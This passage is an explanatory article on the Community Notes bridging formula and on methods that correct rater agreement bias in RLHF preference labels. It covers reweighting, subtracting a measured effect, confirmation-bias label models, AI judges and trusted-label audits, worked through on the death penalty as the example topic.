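| Rater | Position | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent | +1 | 1 | 0 |
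| Supporter | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Both notes have three approvals out of four, so a majority vote can't distinguish them. But only opponents approved note 1, while people on both sides approved note 2.

A position of 0.5 fits note 1 exactly. The formula then predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for opponents and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the supporter, so the note term is 0. Note 2's ratings average 0.67 among opponents, and the supporter rates it 1. The best fit is a position of −0.17 and a note term of 0.33. With raters at +1 and −1, the note term is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the overall mean, so the supporter counts as much as the three opponents together.

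The real system also penalises large values, with a penalty five times heavier on the rater and note terms than on the positions. In the example, this changes the note terms only slightly, to 0.00 and 0.32. The effect is larger when only one side has rated a note. If only the three opponents had rated note 1, its term would be just 0.08 even though all three approved, because the penalties lead the system to attribute the approval mainly to viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues required a note term of at least 0.40 to call a note helpful. Note 2 would reach 0.48 if the third opponent also approved, though a real note needs at least five ratings.

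### Where the neutral point lies

The ratings don't determine which raters are neutral. Suppose we move the three opponents to 0 and the supporter to −2, and raise note 1's term from 0 to 0.5. The formula still predicts 1 for the opponents and 0 for the supporter, but the opponents now count as impartial judges of a good note and the supporter as biased against it.

The penalties are lower for small numbers, so they select from these descriptions one that tends to put zero somewhere among the raters. This convention is reasonable if both sides are about equally biased. If only one side is biased, or if better notes do lean one way, it can lead to counting bias as quality or quality as bias. A reversed-conclusion experiment avoids this problem by holding quality constant.

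### How well it works

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this kind of formula were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the older rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", the reduction was 22%. Democrats and Republicans also found the formula's notes more helpful than the comparison notes, by about 3 and 10 percentage points respectively. The researchers had used this survey to choose among algorithms, so it may overstate the effect of the one they chose. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between the parties.

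X replaced the older rule on 28 February 2022. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the change. Raters' estimated positions became less divided into two camps, including among people active in both periods. X had told contributors about the new rule in a banner, so some may have started to rate with the other side in mind. Other changes on the platform could also explain the shift.

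The evidence that the notes improved is weaker. Ten independent evaluators gave notes from after the change higher scores on average, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155). Bertani and colleagues also report that only about 13% of posts with a note have one that is shown publicly, partly because most notes get few ratings.

A single axis may also be too simple. In the early data, Wojcik and colleagues found that a second axis hardly improved predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second axis did help. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. The researchers acknowledge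 that some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful. But a formula with one axis records a note far from the middle of the second axis as weakly liked, and fails to capture that one group of raters supports it.

### Agreement across sides is not truth

If three informed raters approve an accurate note about global warming and one sceptic rejects it, their ratings are the same as those for note 1, so the accurate note also gets a term of 0. A false note would get a high term if it appealed to a misconception that both sides share. Wojcik and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees a minimum level of accuracy, and that in an extreme case the system might identify good notes only on trivial topics.

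Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined 1.9 million notes and political data from 13 countries. They found that the Community Notes formula captures the main political divisions and selects notes with support from both sides. For the same reason, it publishes too few notes on polarising content, including notes about four recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

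The system can also discard honest minority opinions. In the 2022 version, the program first gave each note a provisional verdict, then dropped raters who matched those verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar filter for note writers, this removed about half of the raters. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 study in which Alimohammadi and others argue that systems based on consensus push minority raters towards the majority's view. They also cite simulations by Truong and others in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

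The question of whether to abolish the death penalty has no agreed answer that the formula could get wrong. A high note term would mean that both sides see merit in an answer, which is close to what a developer wants to know. But the formula could also favour cautious answers over good persuasive ones, even when a user has asked for a speech in favour of abolition.

### Using the formula on preference labels

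A developer could adapt the formula to pairs of answers by replacing the note term with an answer term and using the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The overall mean and the rater term cancel, because they affect both answers equally:

probability of preferring A = σ(difference in answer terms + rater's position × difference in answers' positions)

The developer would then use only the answer terms as rewards. The main obstacle is too little data. Wojcik and colleagues had an average of 18 ratings per note, while OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons for InstructGPT. With one label per pair, the developer can't tell whether raters on the other side would have agreed. Even with several ratings, an early estimate can change. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) describe how displayed notes can lose their helpful status as new ratings arrive, but a model already trained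 on an early estimate would keep what it had learned.

### Reweighting the rater pool

If a developer knows each rater's view of the death penalty, it can skip the viewpoint axis and give labels from the smaller side more weight. In a pool with 70% opponents and 30% supporters, each opponent's label would count as 0.71 and each supporter's as 1.67, so each side would supply half the total weight. In the earlier example with equal biases, A's share of the comparisons would fall from 54.9% to 50%. If one side is more biased than the other, giving the two sides equal total weight won't cancel the bias.

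Weighting makes the result less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. With this pool, 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 840 from a balanced one. If only 5% of raters supported the death penalty, 1,000 weighted labels would be equivalent to about 190, and a few unusual supporters could decide the result.

The developer also has to choose between weighting the two sides equally, to remove the effect of belief, and weighting them to match the national population, to represent public opinion. Population weights would train the majority's view of the death penalty into the model.

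Some evidence suggests that balancing raters politically helps on factual questions. Wojcik and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Allen and others in which small, politically balanced groups of crowd workers could predict whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. A developer who balances ratings by weighting them still needs raters from both sides, because weighting can't supply the opinions of people who never rated anything.

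### Subtracting a measured agreement effect

A more direct correction is possible if the developer has measured β in a reversed-conclusion experiment. When fitting the reward model, it can enter β and each rater's side as known quantities:

probability of preferring A = σ(difference in reward + β × difference in agreement)

With 70% opponents and a β of 0.5, the agreement part alone predicts that A will win 54.9% of comparisons between equally good answers. This accounts for A's entire lead, so the gap between the two rewards is zero. The developer can also enter a different β for each side, so this method can handle one-sided bias, which equal weights cannot.

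The correction depends on an accurate β. If the developer entered 0.25 when the true value was 0.5, about half the reward gap would remain. With the earlier penalty coefficient of 0.1, the trained model would still favour abolition about 73% of the time. If the developer overestimated β, the correction would bias the model towards the minority's side. A β measured on one topic may also be wrong for another, as the large differences among the partisan-bias experiments suggest.

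### Label models that include confirmation bias

Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tried to estimate workers' biases and the correct labels together. Their model is for tasks with two possible labels, one of which people tend to give to statements they like, such as "factual" instead of "opinion". The probability that a worker calls a statement factual is:

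e^(−a × [(1 − p) × (s − c)² + p × z])

Here c is the worker's position from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), and s is the statement's position on the same scale. The correct label, z, is 0 for a factual statement and 1 for an opinion. A worker with p = 1 responds only to the correct label, and a worker with p = 0 responds only to how closely the statement matches their values. The number a sets how readily workers choose "factual" in general.

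If a = 2, a liberal worker with p = 0.5 would mistake a liberal opinion for a factual statement 37% of the time, but a conservative opinion only 14% of the time. A program starts with rough guesses for these unknowns, uses them to estimate the correct labels, uses those labels to improve the guesses, and repeats.

Gemalmaz and Yin tested the model on 110 American crowd workers, who classified 12 statements about gun control. They were told to ignore whether they agreed with an opinion or thought a factual statement was accurate. Workers' politics did not correlate significantly with their mistakes across all 12 statements, but did correlate modestly on the three hardest (−0.255), where workers tended to favour their own side. The model's labels were nearly always more accurate than those from seven other methods, including majority voting, but with only 12 statements, one more correct label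 raises accuracy by 8 percentage points.

In simulations, the model's advantage was greatest when workers were strongly biased and politically divided. When most workers leaned the same way, it did no better than the best existing methods. Developers would most want a correction in that case, but there are too few dissenting labels to reveal the bias most workers share. The researchers also generated the simulated labels with their own formula, which should have favoured their model.

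A simpler method from Wallace and Cai weights labels by how people tend to vote. It beat majority voting by 20 points on F1, an accuracy measure that counts both false alarms and misses. Both methods aim to recover a correct label, so they could help decide whether a source supports an answer's figures, but not whether the state should execute murderers.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

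Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose having an AI judge look for signs of bias in each label. The judge reads the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, then estimates the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The higher that probability, the less the comparison counts when developers train the reward model:

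weight = σ(k × (threshold − probability of bias))

The weight falls to one half at the threshold, and k sets how sharply it falls. The weight, which Horter and colleagues call β for the rater's rationality, multiplies the difference in reward inside the Bradley-Terry formula. It is unrelated to the agreement weight. Because the judge assesses the rater's choice as well as the question, a rater who avoids a common mistake keeps full influence.

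The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke errors such as the sunk cost fallacy, where people persist with something because of what they have already put into it. Simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time without training on these labels, 1.8% after the usual training on them, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted weights.

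That is a large improvement, but it depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. For the 21 types that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with ordinary training. For the four types where the judge did little better than guessing, accuracy rose by a point at most. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type to find cases where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its scores in those cases.

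An agreement effect would be much harder to recognise. Every question in these tests had a best answer, so a biased choice was also a wrong one. But preferring the case for abolition isn't wrong in itself, so the judge would have to guess why the rater preferred it.

The judge may also be biased. Suppose a balanced pool prefers A half the time, but a judge biased towards abolition halves the weight of every label for B. The reward model would then score A about 0.84 higher, more than four times the gap that the 70% majority produced. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend doing so for biases that psychologists have established over many years, but that defence is weaker when people disagree about values.

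### A small set of trusted labels

Xia and colleagues correct a large set of AI labels by subtracting the error measured on a small set that humans have also labelled. The same arithmetic could correct ordinary raters if the developer had a group it trusted more. Suppose ordinary raters choose the answer for abolition in 55% of all comparisons. On a sample of 500 pairs, they also choose it 55% of the time, while the trusted group chooses it 50%. The developer subtracts the 5-point difference from the 55% for the whole set. Xia and colleagues apply the subtraction to the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, so that it affects individual answers and not just the average.

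Xia and colleagues prove that fewer trusted labels are needed when the two sources rarely disagree. Measuring a small bias still takes many labels. If the groups disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the 5-point estimate from 500 pairs has a margin of error of about 4 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 7,600 pairs.

To test the method, the researchers reversed 40% of the labels in a dataset at random and then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the data. On a task of writing positive film reviews, the corrected model beat its starting version 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a model trained in the ordinary way on the mixed labels and 96.1% for one trained on entirely correct labels. However, the preferences in this task came from an AI model rather than people. Random reversals also differ from an agreement effect, because they would shrink a 70% majority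 to 54% but leave the same answer ahead on average, whereas a belief that raters share can put the worse answer ahead.

### Who could supply trusted labels

Anyone with an atlas could supply trusted labels for answers about the capital of Australia. Climate scientists could do the same for the causes of global warming, though some raters and users wouldn't accept their authority. Wojcik and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side. A developer can reasonably use expert labels without everyone's consent when the evidence is strong, but it should expect people to dispute the correction too.

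No profession has comparable authority on whether to abolish the death penalty. On such questions, a small set of labels can shift results towards the outlook of whoever supplied them. In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) used a fifth of an existing dataset to adjust language models' outputs so that they would label the politics of tweets as a given annotator would. One model's agreement with the dataset's labels rose from 47% to 67%. The technique would work just as well for an annotator with the opposite politics. If a developer's trusted group opposed the death penalty, a correction based on its labels could make a balanced dataset favour abolition.

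A politically mixed panel that scores sources, coverage and reasoning separately would be a better choice, although its judgements of reasoning may still reflect belief. Developers could also construct pairs of answers so that they know the correct label. For example, if a model writes two equally good answers that reach opposite conclusions about the death penalty, the correct label is a tie. People from both sides would need to check that the answers were equally good, but nobody would have to decide which conclusion was right.

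| Method | What the developer needs | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint axis | Many overlapping ratings from both sides | Shared mistakes, and low scores for accurate answers that one side rejects |
| Reweighting | Each rater's view on the topic | Unequal bias between the sides, and shared mistakes |
| Subtracting β | Each rater's view and an experimental estimate of β | Any error in that estimate, and shared mistakes |
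| Confirmation-bias model | Several labels per item from politically varied raters | The majority's bias in a lopsided pool |
| Down-weighting | A judge that can recognise biased choices | Biases that the judge misses or shares |
| Trusted labels | A group with less bias than the ordinary raters | The trusted group's own bias |

### Auditing rater data

A developer can also use pairs of equally good answers to test whether it needs a correction. It could mix these pairs into raters' normal work and survey the raters separately about their views on the topic. Suppose opponents of the death penalty choose the answer for abolition 62.2% of the time and supporters choose it 37.8% of the time. In log-odds, these are +0.5 and −0.5, which gives a β of 0.5 and no difference in quality. About 125 raters, split evenly between the two sides and each judging one pair, would give an 80% chance of detecting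 an effect of this size.

The developer should repeat the audit on several topics, since a rater pool may be biased about abortion but not about taxes. It should also count how often each filter or weight reduces each side's influence. If a quality check removes 10% of opponents' labels and 30% of supporters', either the supporters did worse work or the check is biased against them. The equally good pairs can help distinguish these explanations, because a check for careless work should reject preferences for either conclusion equally often.
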